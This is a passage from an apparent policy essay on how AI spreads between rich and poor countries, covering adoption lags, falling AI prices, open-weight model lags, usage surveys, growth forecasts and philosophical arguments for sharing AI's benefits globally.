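The delay has a different form in poor countries. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied how technologies spread between countries over the last two centuries. They distinguished the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from the intensity of use, which is how much the country uses it after it arrives. If a country gets its first tractor ten years after tractors were invented, the lag is ten years, whether its farmers then buy a hundred tractors or a hundred thousand.

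Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries have converged, so new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner relative to rich ones than they once did. But poor countries have fallen further behind in how intensively they use the technologies they have. When Comin and Mestieri calculated how these two trends would affect productivity, the result resembled the actual history of world incomes. Differences in lags account for a significant part of the growing gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity account for the gap that opened in the twentieth.

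This is stronger evidence than Ding's cases in one respect, since it covers many more countries. Comin and Mestieri (2014), an earlier version of the paper, drew on 25 major technologies. The findings also weaken a common argument for sharing AI. Publishing a model's weights almost eliminates the adoption lag, but that lag was already shrinking. On these findings, low use of technologies that had already arrived kept poor countries poor in the twentieth century, and a country that has the weights but few users is in the same position. The study does not establish why poor countries use technologies less. Low income may itself be part of the reason, since many people in poor countries cannot afford tractors or electricity.

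### A formula for the gain

A simple formula brings these points together:

gain = share of the economy that adopts × productivity gain where adopted

The adoption share here is the share of output produced by firms that adopt. If firms that produce a tenth of a country's output adopt a system that makes them 20% more productive, national output rises by about 2%.

Suppose Country A invents an AI system that raises productivity by 30% wherever a firm uses it properly. Ten years later, firms producing 10% of A's output use it. Country B started two years after A with an older and weaker system, which raises productivity by 15%. By the same date, firms producing 40% of B's output use the weaker system.

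| | Share that adopts | Gain where adopted | Gain to the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, the inventor | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Country B, the follower | 40% | 15% | 6% |

B gains twice as much as A, although its system is only half as good. From A's current position, each extra percentage point of adoption would add 0.3 points to its output, while each extra point of performance would add only 0.1. A would therefore do better to spread its existing system than to improve it, unless a point of adoption costs more than three times as much as a point of performance.

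B, by contrast, would add 0.15 points to its output with an extra point of adoption and 0.4 with an extra point of performance. If B could switch all its users to A's system, its gain would double to 12%. Good adopters therefore have the most to gain from access to the frontier. This gives B a reason to ask for access, but if A regards B as a rival, the size of B's gain is also a reason for A to refuse.

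The result depends on how fast A and B adopt the technology and on the size of their economies. In the example, A's adoption grows by one percentage point a year and B's by five. If A's grew by two points a year, A would stay ahead of B until the tenth year, when both would reach 20% adoption and a gain of 6%. If A's economy produces $20 trillion a year and B's $5 trillion, A's 3% gain is worth $600 billion and B's 6% gain is worth $300 billion. B's people have gained more relative to their income, but A has more new money to spend on research or weapons.

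The formula leaves out the cost of adoption and assumes that every adopter gains equally, although the firms with the most to gain usually adopt first. It also omits capabilities that are valuable only because a rival lacks them, and the case for a frontier lead relies on those capabilities.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar analysis to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that its effects will arrive at the pace that people and organisations change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean unimportant.

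Forecasts about AI often treat several distinct steps as one. Researchers invent methods and train more capable models. Companies build products on top of them. People and organisations then decide whether to adopt the products, and over a longer period they change their work, rules and institutions to suit them. Each step has its own obstacles, so rapid progress in one is weak evidence of rapid progress in the next. Passing a bar examination shows that a model can answer examination questions, but a law firm also needs to know how often the model invents a precedent, who is liable when it does, and whether checking its output takes longer than doing the work.

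Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests, but when independent researchers evaluated it on hospital patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases and produced many false alarms. Hospitals can learn how often such a tool makes mistakes only by using it, and they have to start cautiously. They would have to do the same with a better model, even though it would make fewer errors.

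Their argument is most convincing for hospitals, courts and power grids, and weaker for work that a computer can check. A programmer can test AI-written code within minutes at little risk, and no regulator has to approve it. Adoption could therefore be fast in software while remaining slow in medicine, and an average across the two would be inaccurate for both.

### How well the argument holds up

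Much of Ding's evidence consists of three cases that one author chose and interpreted. Scholars usually call these episodes industrial revolutions, so the choice of cases is not arbitrary, but Ding had more freedom in deciding which technology explains each one. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, yet on David's figures it supplied very little factory power in 1899, so it spread too late to explain much of America's rise before the war. Interchangeable manufacturing fits the dates better. A critic could say that the theory succeeds because Ding can look for whichever technology was spreading at the right time.

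Drezner makes the related objection that the theory works only in hindsight. He agrees with Ding that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but a government needs to know which technologies are general-purpose before it spends money on them. Ding replies that patents offer an early clue, since those that cite machine learning come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology. He also admits that forecasters have been wrong before, as when many expected nanotechnology to transform the economy. In the same roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask for a clearer account of which schools and training systems work, independent of whether diffusion later succeeded. Ding concedes that he does not specify one. In a statistical chapter of his book, he examines the link between software engineering skills and computer use across a wider set of countries,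 but he does not test whether either leads to national power.

Ding's theory mostly leaves out politics, as Drezner also observes. Diffusion benefits many people a little, while support for a leading industry benefits a few firms that know exactly what they stand to gain, so those firms will lobby harder. A government may therefore fund a national champion even if it completely accepts Ding's argument.

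Ding's work has a more basic limitation as a guide to whether to share AI, because he wants to explain why some states become more powerful than others, and national power is a poor measure of human benefit. His first success story is Britain between 1780 and 1840. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimates that output per worker rose by 46% over those years while real wages rose by 12%. Power is also relative, so one country can gain it only if others lose it, whereas every country can become more productive at once. Ding does not claim to cover everything governments care about, and told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his testimony mainly concerned economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security (Ding, 2023).

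Ding's theory is about power, so it supports adoption at home more directly than sharing abroad. If wide adoption makes a country strong, helping a rival adopt makes the rival strong. An American official could accept everything Ding writes about Britain and Japan and conclude that Washington should restrict Chinese companies' access to the tools and chips they need for adoption, as well as for invention. Ding instead thinks that American policymakers concentrate too much on stopping inventions from leaking to China, and that turning away Chinese students would shrink the pool of engineers on which American diffusion depends. His argument is about America's own interests, so the case for sharing with everyone needs a further premise, either that other people's gains count equally or that the country that shares also benefits from them.

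Someone also has to invent the technology first. If Country A had never trained its system, Country B would have had nothing to follow, and both gains in the table would be zero. Ding accepts that a country must stay fairly close to the frontier, and he says that even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity growth from abroad. But not every country can rely on this at once. The formula describes how to get the most from an invention but doesn't cover who will pay for the next one.

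The most serious doubt about applying this history to AI is that AI might speed up its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI system might write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, draft the new procedures and train the staff. Wei and Solingen raise the related possibility that AI is a special case because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate. Jordan Schneider, the ChinaTalk interviewer, adds that businesses today have a national market and venture capital, which early adopters of electricity mostly lacked. Ding still expects AI adoption to take decades. In the EIG interview, he argued that commercial use would be messier than laboratory progress and that organisations would still need people to deploy and monitor the systems.

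The disagreement depends on what causes the delay. If the main cause is a shortage of engineers, AI could remove it, and a wide base of human skills would matter less than Ding thinks. Access to models and chips would then matter more, which would strengthen whoever controls them. If the main causes are liability, regulation, trust and the need to see how a system performs on real patients, a more capable model will help only a little. The history of electricity doesn't show which kind of obstacle matters more, because the factory owners who kept their old shafts faced both.

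### China's diffusion deficit

Ding's best-known application of the theory is to China. Analysts usually judge a country's technological strength by its research spending, leading scientists and patents. These measure what the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) calls innovation capacity, as opposed to diffusion capacity. When Ding sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, an annual comparison of countries, into these two groups, China's average rank was about 14th on innovation and about 47th on diffusion. He concluded that China was far from being a scientific and technological superpower. An essay in China Leadership Monitor found a similar "implementation gap" in AI, citing the limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled practitioners.

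Newer figures are only partly consistent with this. In his 2025 reply to the roundtable, Ding noted that China's total output was around 65% of America's and that the productivity gap was wider. He still thought the United States was well placed to win the race to diffuse AI. But an economy-wide productivity gap mostly reflects how well a country has absorbed older technologies. On AI itself, the official China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. Kang also notes that, according to Ding's own book, productivity improvements produced 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. A country that was generally bad at absorbing technology could hardly have grown that way, even with so much room to catch up.

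The user count does not refute Ding, because it gives someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same weight as a factory that has rebuilt its production line around AI. But his rankings predate the current generation of AI tools, and they measured the spread of technologies that may depend on different skills. A fairer test would compare how many working hours involve AI at similar Chinese and American firms, and whether that use has raised output per worker.

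## How fast AI spreads between countries, and what holds it back

Claims about how fast AI spreads often rely on prices and model releases, which don't measure use but are easier to observe than hours of work done with AI. A capability can become cheap, or appear in a model that anyone may download, long before many people use it in their work. Since 2023, new capabilities have often become cheap and downloadable within months. Productive use takes longer, and its extent differs greatly between rich and poor countries.

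### How soon a capability becomes cheap

*The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, a price of $100 would fall to about $8 in a year, which is the thirteenfold annual fall that Epoch AI reported in its newsletter in September 2026.

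Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes how Emberson and Roodman used five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: two in mathematics, one in graduate-level science, and two made up of chess and other game puzzles. For each score, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at a given date. They counted the whole cost of an answer because developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

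OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, at about $0.30 a question. In 2026, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less. The 75% is adjusted for guessing. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right, and a model that gets 81.25% right is three-quarters of the way from there to a perfect score.

The price falls fastest just after a capability first appears. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it drops by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. If each rate lasted a year, the first would cut the price of an answer by a factor of about 75, and the second by a factor of just under five. A user who waits six months therefore pays far less than the first customers did. One possible reason for the fast early drop, which the paper does not test, is that the first company to reach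 a level can charge extra until competitors arrive.

Emberson and Roodman also compared AI with older technologies. DNA sequencing became 1.84 times cheaper each year between 2001 and 2025, while household electricity in the United States became only 1.05 times cheaper each year between 1892 and 1973. They warn that the comparison is loose because AI services change much more from year to year than a unit of electricity does. They also have only three years of data. Developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, which would make performance look cheaper than it is. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that prices fell faster on the tests without randomised elements, which suggests that some of this has happened.

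Other researchers get very different rates, mostly because they hold different things constant. Epoch AI earlier tracked the price per token at which models matched older ones on six benchmarks, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated the cost of running benchmarks at a given level of performance. Both looked at the cheapest suitable model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead built an index from the list prices of models across the whole range of capability. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports what American businesses on the spending platform Ramp actually paid.

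| Source | What it measures | How fast the price fell |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier study | Price per token at a fixed benchmark score | 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the score |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a given benchmark performance | 5 to 10 times a year |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest answer at a fixed score, counting all tokens | 13 times a year |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability, across the market | About 40% a year, or 1.7 times |
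| Roytburg, on Ramp's data | Average price per token that firms paid | 41% between March and September 2026 |

The 95% interval for Zhu's rate is wide, from about 10% to 59% a year, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. The Ramp figure reflects some price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, but also firms moving their staff from the best models to cheaper ones.

Buyers care about the price of a completed task, and the evidence that this price has fallen steeply is weaker. Zhu concludes that "the data do not establish a quality-adjusted decline" per completed task. The data are too weak to settle the question, and Zhu says the analysis cannot be used to test Emberson and Roodman's result. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, applied to all earlier months, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest at some level in Epoch's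 data.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about analogue circuits, allows a more direct comparison. Among questions that both older and recent models answered with full credit, the median cost of a full-credit answer fell only from $0.052 to $0.039. It fell because cheaper models could now answer correctly. For any one question, the cost of a full-credit answer rose, since answer length grew faster than token prices fell. Yet the cost of reaching a given overall score dropped sharply, and recent models could reliably answer nearly two-thirds of the questions for about a cent each.

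These findings are compatible because someone who needs only what the best model could do a year ago can now buy it very cheaply, while someone who always wants the best model, or has a harder job, keeps paying for long answers. Epoch AI makes this point about tasks that need many steps. Each step uses computation every time a user runs the task, so the developer cannot spread that cost over more customers as it can with training. On *Razavi-Bench*, a score of about 88% cost under $3 for 150 answers, and gaining the remaining 3.5 points to reach the top score cost another $20. Many uses in a follower country, such as translating a notice, summarising a file or checking an invoice, need only the cheaper level of performance, so they benefit from the fall in price.

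### How soon it appears in open-weight models

A foreign company can later raise a low price, or its government can order it to stop selling. A downloaded model carries neither risk, so countries behind the frontier also care how soon a capability reaches open-weight models.

The best-known estimate of the lag comes from Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, who reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate was three months and 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since October 2025 as a slight widening, but a one-month difference between two averages is too small to show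 a trend.

The distance between two models can be measured as a lag in months between the dates they reached the same score, or as a gap in points between their scores on the same date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a formula for the lag, using a different index from the company Artificial Analysis. If an open model released on date D scores S, and the first closed model to score at least S appeared on date T, the lag is D − T. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which the closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, a gap of 9 points.

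The formula leaves out the lag at scores that followers have not yet reached. In the example, the lag at a score of 51 was 3.4 months, but the lag at 60 was still unknown because no open model had reached it. If open developers took ten months to reach 60, the short lag at 51 would have been a poor guide to what followers were missing in the meantime.

The lag also varies with the task. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag on hacking tasks, which matters more for security, could be different. For ordinary commercial work, the gap may already be small. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that made closed models so profitable. By contrast,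 it argues, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it drew in January 2025.

Large open models still need expensive servers, which is a problem for poor countries. Smaller open models take longer to match the best systems but are far easier to run. In 2025, Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A university in Lusaka with one good desktop computer could therefore run a model nearly as capable as the previous year's best, though only for one or two people at a time.

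Few American firms use open-source or Chinese models, even though they are available. Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp do. These firms can afford the alternatives and face little risk that Washington will cut them off, so they have less reason to switch than firms elsewhere. Microsoft has estimated that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

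### Who uses AI, and how anyone knows

Three kinds of count allow comparisons between countries. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute published the widest, *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, in January 2026. It estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product during a six-month period. Microsoft starts from anonymised records of activity on its own products, then adjusts for its share of devices and how many people have internet access in each country.

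Between the first and second halves of 2025, estimated AI use rose from 22.9% to 24.7% in the Global North and from 13.1% to 14.1% in the Global South. Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap did grow from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. But use grew by nearly 8% in both groups, so the South kept pace from a lower base. It would have to grow faster than the North to close the gap.

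The country rankings fit the distinction between invention and diffusion well. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 64%, while the United States, home to most frontier AI companies, ranked 24th at about 28%.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* measures use of one AI model, the company's own Claude. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. In the September 2025 report, Singapore scored about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. A country with 1% higher output per person had about 0.7% more use per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person. It is unclear from this pattern whether income causes use or both depend on something else, such as schooling.

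In surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20% of firms with at least ten employees reported using some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania. Firms in both countries are in the same single market and can buy the same models, so access to models can explain little of this eightfold difference. Romania has good broadband, but it has fewer specialists and more small firms in trades with little use for AI. Making every model free would probably not remove whatever holds its firms back.

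| Count | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People who used a generative AI product in a half-year | How often they used it and for what; it relies on adjustments where Microsoft has few users |
| Anthropic | Each country's share of Claude use, relative to its population | Everyone who uses another model, and countries where Anthropic does not sell, including China |
| Eurostat | Firms with ten or more employees that use at least one AI technology | Smaller firms, how much work has changed, and the whole world outside Europe |

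Microsoft and Anthropic sell AI, so both gain from showing that demand is growing and that large markets remain open. Each company also chooses its own definitions, and outsiders cannot check the underlying records. This is no reason to think the figures are false, and Anthropic publishes unflattering ones about its reach in poor countries. Eurostat has no product to sell and asks much the same questions each year, but statistical offices in most low-income countries run no comparable survey. Independent evidence is therefore scarcest in the countries where diffusion matters most to the argument for sharing.

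### What one user needs

Suppose Grace keeps the accounts of a farmers' cooperative in a market town in Malawi. She wants AI to draft letters to buyers, find mistakes in the ledger and help decide when to sell the maize.

First, Grace needs electricity. The World Bank estimates that nearly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa lack it. Her office has power, but it fails on some afternoons, so she needs a battery or has to plan her work around the cuts.

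People also need internet access to use AI. According to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, 94% of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income ones. If every connected person in a typical low-income country used AI, adoption there would only roughly match the Global North's average of 24.7%.

Computing power is less of an obstacle for Grace than it may seem. Since 30 July 2026, OpenAI has charged $0.20 per million tokens that Luna reads and $1.20 per million that it writes. A question with 2,000 tokens of background and a 1,000-token answer therefore costs $0.0016. If Grace asks fifty of these each working day, she pays $1.76 for a month of 22 working days, probably less than her data plan and the battery cost.

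A lack of computing power can also hold back a government's use of AI. A health ministry may not want to send patient records abroad, or to depend on a service that a foreign government can suspend, in which case it needs servers at home. High-income countries had 77% of the world's colocation capacity in June 2025 and low-income countries had less than 0.1%, according to World Bank figures reported in Huxiu's *从人工智能“时代之问”到29国签署协定* (2026). Colocation centres rent space to other organisations, so these figures exclude the data centres that the largest cloud companies build for themselves. The article also includes an estimate that the United States has about 20,000 times as many secure internet servers per person as a typical low-income country. Most of those servers host websites and cannot run a large model, but the gap shows roughly how little digital infrastructure such a country has to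 build on.

Grace writes to buyers in English, but the farmers speak Chichewa. Models have far less Chichewa text than English text to learn from, so she has to expect more mistakes. Models also tend to split such languages into more tokens. If a Chichewa sentence took three times as many tokens as an English one, her monthly bill would rise to about $5, which she could still afford. The errors are a bigger problem, because a farmer who misreads a contract may lose a season's income.

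She also needs to know when the model is wrong. If she cannot estimate a percentage, she will have trouble noticing that the model has calculated one badly. Amit Kapoor and Sheen Zutshi argue in the Hindustan Times that cheap AI makes this kind of skill scarcer relative to everything else, because educating people still takes decades. Their example is India, where a 2024 national assessment of more than 2.1 million pupils found weak foundations in later grades, especially in mathematics.

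Finally, the cooperative has to change how it works. Grace can use AI to write letters faster right away, but this saves perhaps an hour a day. Using AI to decide when to sell could be worth much more, but someone would have to copy years of paper ledgers into a computer, a committee would have to be willing to hold back maize based on a forecast, and the store would have to be dry enough to keep it. A better model would help with copying the ledgers but hardly at all with the other two.

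A rough calculation gives a sense of how much difference a free model makes. Suppose that 80% of small organisations in a country like Grace's met each of the six requirements, which is a generous assumption, and that meeting one did not affect the chance of meeting another. Then about 26% (0.8 to the sixth power) would meet all six. If a donor completely removed the compute obstacle, the share would rise to about 33%.

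In practice, the same organisations often lack several things. In the extreme case where the same 20% lacked everything, a donor who provided only compute would add no users. How much free access helps therefore depends on how many people lack only access. There may be many such people in Singapore or Bengaluru and few in rural Malawi.

Even when people use AI successfully, their country can gain little lasting benefit. Huxiu observes that a country may have many people using AI but too few engineers to adapt it, and so be left with only usage records and a bill. This could happen with American or Chinese models, open or closed, if local people never learn to modify them.

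### What the growth estimates assume

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, gave Reuters their estimates of how much AI could add to growth. According to the Financial Express, the IMF expects AI to add up to half a percentage point a year to world economic growth over the medium term. The OECD expects it to add between 0.4 and 1.2 points a year to productivity growth in its member countries. Over ten years, that would make productivity 4% to 13% higher than it would otherwise be.

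The IMF's figure is an upper limit that assumes countries adopt AI effectively, and the OECD's figure does not cover most developing countries. Under the adoption formula, gains of this size require a lot of adoption. If AI makes adopting firms 20% more productive, adding 0.4 percentage points to annual growth requires firms that produce another 2% of national output to adopt it each year, and adding 1.2 points requires another 6%. All of the surveys count firms as adopters by a much lower standard than a 20% productivity gain.

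Much of the disagreement about growth comes from confusing exposure with use. Economists call a job exposed when AI could do or speed up a substantial part of it. A bookkeeper's job in Lilongwe may be as exposed as one in London, even if only the London firm has the software. The IMF estimates that around 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, told Reuters that there is "a large gap between exposure and actual use", because businesses make limited use of AI in their core work and lag behind consumers in adopting it.

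Era Dabla-Norris, a deputy director at the IMF, said that evidence of economy-wide productivity gains is so far much weaker than the scale of investment might suggest. She added that the critical question for many developing countries is whether they can adopt and spread AI at all.

The World Bank is more hopeful. Its *World Development Report 2026* describes AI as "a rare path to greater prosperity" for developing countries, which could skip older technologies as they skipped fixed telephone lines. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* disputes the comparison, arguing that mobile phones gave poor people a service they had lacked, whereas AI threatens jobs that many of them hoped to get. Call centres employ more than 17 million people worldwide, and Africa needs 21 million new jobs a year to keep up with its population. The essay has a point about employment, which the adoption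 formula leaves out. A country can produce more with AI and still be worse off if foreign suppliers take the gains while its own workers lose wages.

Its argument about growth in rich countries is less persuasive. The essay notes that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise output by "only 20 percent". Over ten years, that would be about 1.8% a year, well above the top of the OECD's range. It is doubtful whether productivity would double, since that depends on reorganising courts, factories and banks.

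These findings partly support both sides of the dispute between sharing and leading. Follower countries gain from falling prices and open models without reaching the frontier, and most of that benefit arrives within a year or two of an invention. This weakens any claim that a country must lead to use AI. But the price of a capability can fall thirteenfold in a year while the share of firms that use it well grows by a few percentage points, and access alone has not yet produced large gains detectable in national statistics.

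Larger gains may still follow the weak productivity figures of 2026, because firms look unproductive while they retrain staff and reorganise. In many poor countries, though, there is little sign that firms are making that investment. Another thirteenfold fall in price would save Grace about $1.60 a month, but she would still have to pay for a battery and for someone to copy out the ledgers.

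## Who has a claim to the benefits, and who pays for invention

Whether anyone owes Grace, the Malawian bookkeeper, more than a free model is a moral question that adoption figures cannot settle. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), two philosophers at Google DeepMind, argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, even if they did nothing to produce it. They count goods or services as a material benefit only if a person can actually use them, so a model file that Grace may download but has no computer to run would not qualify.

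The paper's claim covers technologies that transform many areas of life and could create enormous value. Its authors expect AI to be one of them, but the argument would still hold for other technologies if AI were not. Their employer develops frontier models and so has an interest in the answer, though the paper presents only the authors' own views.

### The forceps and the seat belt

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mother and child in births where the alternatives were often fatal. For more than three generations they hid the instrument in bags and under drapes so that only their own patients would benefit. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device in 1723. In 1813 a visitor to the family's old house in Essex found three pairs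 of the original forceps under the floor.

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt in 1959. Volvo filed an open patent, which let other manufacturers use the design without royalties, and the belt spread quickly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that it has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

The history of the forceps is less clear-cut than this contrast. According to the historian Adrian Wilson, Hugh Chamberlen sold the secret around 1694 to a group of Dutch surgeons, who, with their successors, kept selling it secretly until about 1750. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that forceps became standard within a decade of Palfijn's demonstration, but the Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps* notes that extensive use took time even after the instrument was common knowledge in the 1730s. Ending the secrecy made wide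 use possible, but practitioners still had to learn the technique.

The seat-belt estimate includes some people who would have survived even if Volvo had charged other carmakers a royalty. Volvo made its money by selling cars, so it did not need royalties to cover the cost of developing the belt. A company that sells only access to its AI model has no other product to cover its costs.

### Five arguments for a claim to benefit

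Everyone has a human right to the basic goods of a decent life, such as food, health care and education. When a technology is the only way to provide these goods, or the best feasible one, people who lack them have a claim to it. In an emergency such as an epidemic, this claim can override the owner's exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that few uses of AI meet this condition yet. They also accept that the argument gives no further claim to people whose basic needs are met, and that human rights law places duties mainly on states. They answer the last point by arguing that when states fail, the duty passes to whoever is able to help. An awkward consequence is that a company's duties grow as its product improves and as governments behave worse.

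**Beneficence.** A person who can do something extraordinarily good at little sacrifice to herself ought to do it. Spreading the benefits of AI widely would be such an act, so it would be wrong of developers not to do it. This argument covers every benefit AI can bring and everyone who could receive it, however well off they are. The authors raise the objection that building advanced AI takes vast amounts of money and effort, and reply that what matters is the size of the sacrifice relative to the gain. But the premise was easy to accept largely because the sacrifice was small in absolute terms. Most people agree that a passer-by should ruin her coat to save a stranger's life, but fewer agree that she should sell her house to save several, although the gain would again far outweigh the sacrifice.

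**The luck of birthplace.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. If it is unfair that some people are worse off through no fault of their own, and if the fortunate have a responsibility to reduce such unfairness, then the fortunate should use technology to do so, because access to it strongly affects a country's prospects. The argument applies wherever birth makes people's chances unequal, whatever caused the inequality. One objection is that money might do more good than technology. Grace, for example, might prefer a battery to a free subscription. One reply is that large transfers of money are not happening and technology is an effective alternative. But a government that refuses to send money may also refuse to share technology. Many people who find the lottery of birth unfair also deny that unfairness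 alone creates a duty.

AI developers draw on centuries of mathematics and science, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole. They also depend on people alive today, among them teachers, miners and the taxpayers who fund universities and power grids. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that developers should add to the shared stock of knowledge they draw on, and that everyone who contributes should get something back. Robert Nozick argued that passively receiving a public good does not oblige people to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies are not passive, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

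It is harder to show that this argument covers everyone. Some fishers, or the inhabitants of a remote island, may have contributed nothing to AI. The authors reply that nobody can trace contributions in detail, so the practical course is to make sure everyone benefits. This is a good reason for a generous rule, but it does not show that developers owe those people anything. The authors suggest that a universal claim might also need the premise that humanity owns natural resources in common.

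**Global economic justice.** Many philosophers apply principles of fair distribution within a state because its members cooperate, live under enforced rules, and cannot easily opt out. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy now has the same features, and that it is unjust even by undemanding standards. About 650 million people go hungry, for example, while trade rules often shelter industries in rich countries at the expense of those in poorer ones. Everyone who takes part in this economy shares a duty to repair it, and those with more power may have a larger share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore conclude that whoever controls advanced technology should use it to spread benefits widely, at least while the injustice lasts. They acknowledge that theorists disagree about how much global justice requires, and that the duty may fall first on wealthy states, which could reform the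 trade rules directly.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that none of these arguments is decisive alone, but that together they create a strong presumption, though other considerations could still outweigh it. The arguments from human rights, birthplace and economic justice rely on the idea that when others fail to carry out a duty, it passes to those who can. Someone who rejects this idea could agree that the world's poor have a claim to help and still deny that AI developers have to provide it. The other two arguments do not rely on this idea.

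Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also leave open whether developers or governments should meet the claim by releasing a model free of charge, subsidising it, selling access at prices that exclude few people, or redistributing some of the profits. An American official who wants to keep the best models closed and sell access to them could therefore accept the claim, provided people in poor countries could afford and use the service. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone would achieve this, because the infrastructure needed to benefit from AI is so unevenly distributed.

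### The right to share in science

Governments have already recognised a version of this claim. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Its second paragraph protects authors' moral and material interests in what they produce. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) made both into treaty obligations. China ratified the covenant in 2001, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

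*General comment No. 25* (2020), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, is the most detailed official account of what the right to benefit from science requires. States must use the maximum of their available resources to work towards the right, and must act against discrimination immediately. As a priority, they must ensure access to applications of science that are critical to health and other basic rights, and direct public research money to the greatest needs. The public should have access to the findings and data of state-funded research. Richer states should help poorer ones build up research and training, and states should share the benefits of science internationally "with due incentives and regulations". States must also monitor how the multinational companies they control behave abroad.

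The committee permits restrictions that are set out in law, promote the general welfare and are proportionate. Where several measures would work, a state has to choose the one that restricts rights least. Under this test, a government that cut off all foreign users from a model would need to show that a narrower rule could not have dealt with the danger. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the comment is a non-binding interpretation. A state can therefore accept the covenant and dispute the committee's reading of it.

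### Priority, entitlement and control

A government may agree that foreigners have a claim to the benefits and still put its own citizens first. It taxes its citizens, makes laws they must obey and answers to them at elections, none of which is true of a farmer in Malawi. The philosopher John Rawls applied his principles of distribution to the institutions of a single society. But giving citizens priority does not mean excluding everyone else. A mother may pay for her own child's schooling before a stranger's, but that does not justify withholding a textbook her child has finished with. The case for priority is much stronger when sharing would harm citizens, for instance by helping foreign attackers hack their hospitals.

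Developers can also argue that they are entitled to what they made. Nozick gave the example of a medical researcher who synthesises a new drug and sells it only on his own terms. He has taken nothing from anyone, since other people are no worse off than before the drug existed. The Chamberlens could have defended their secrecy in the same way.

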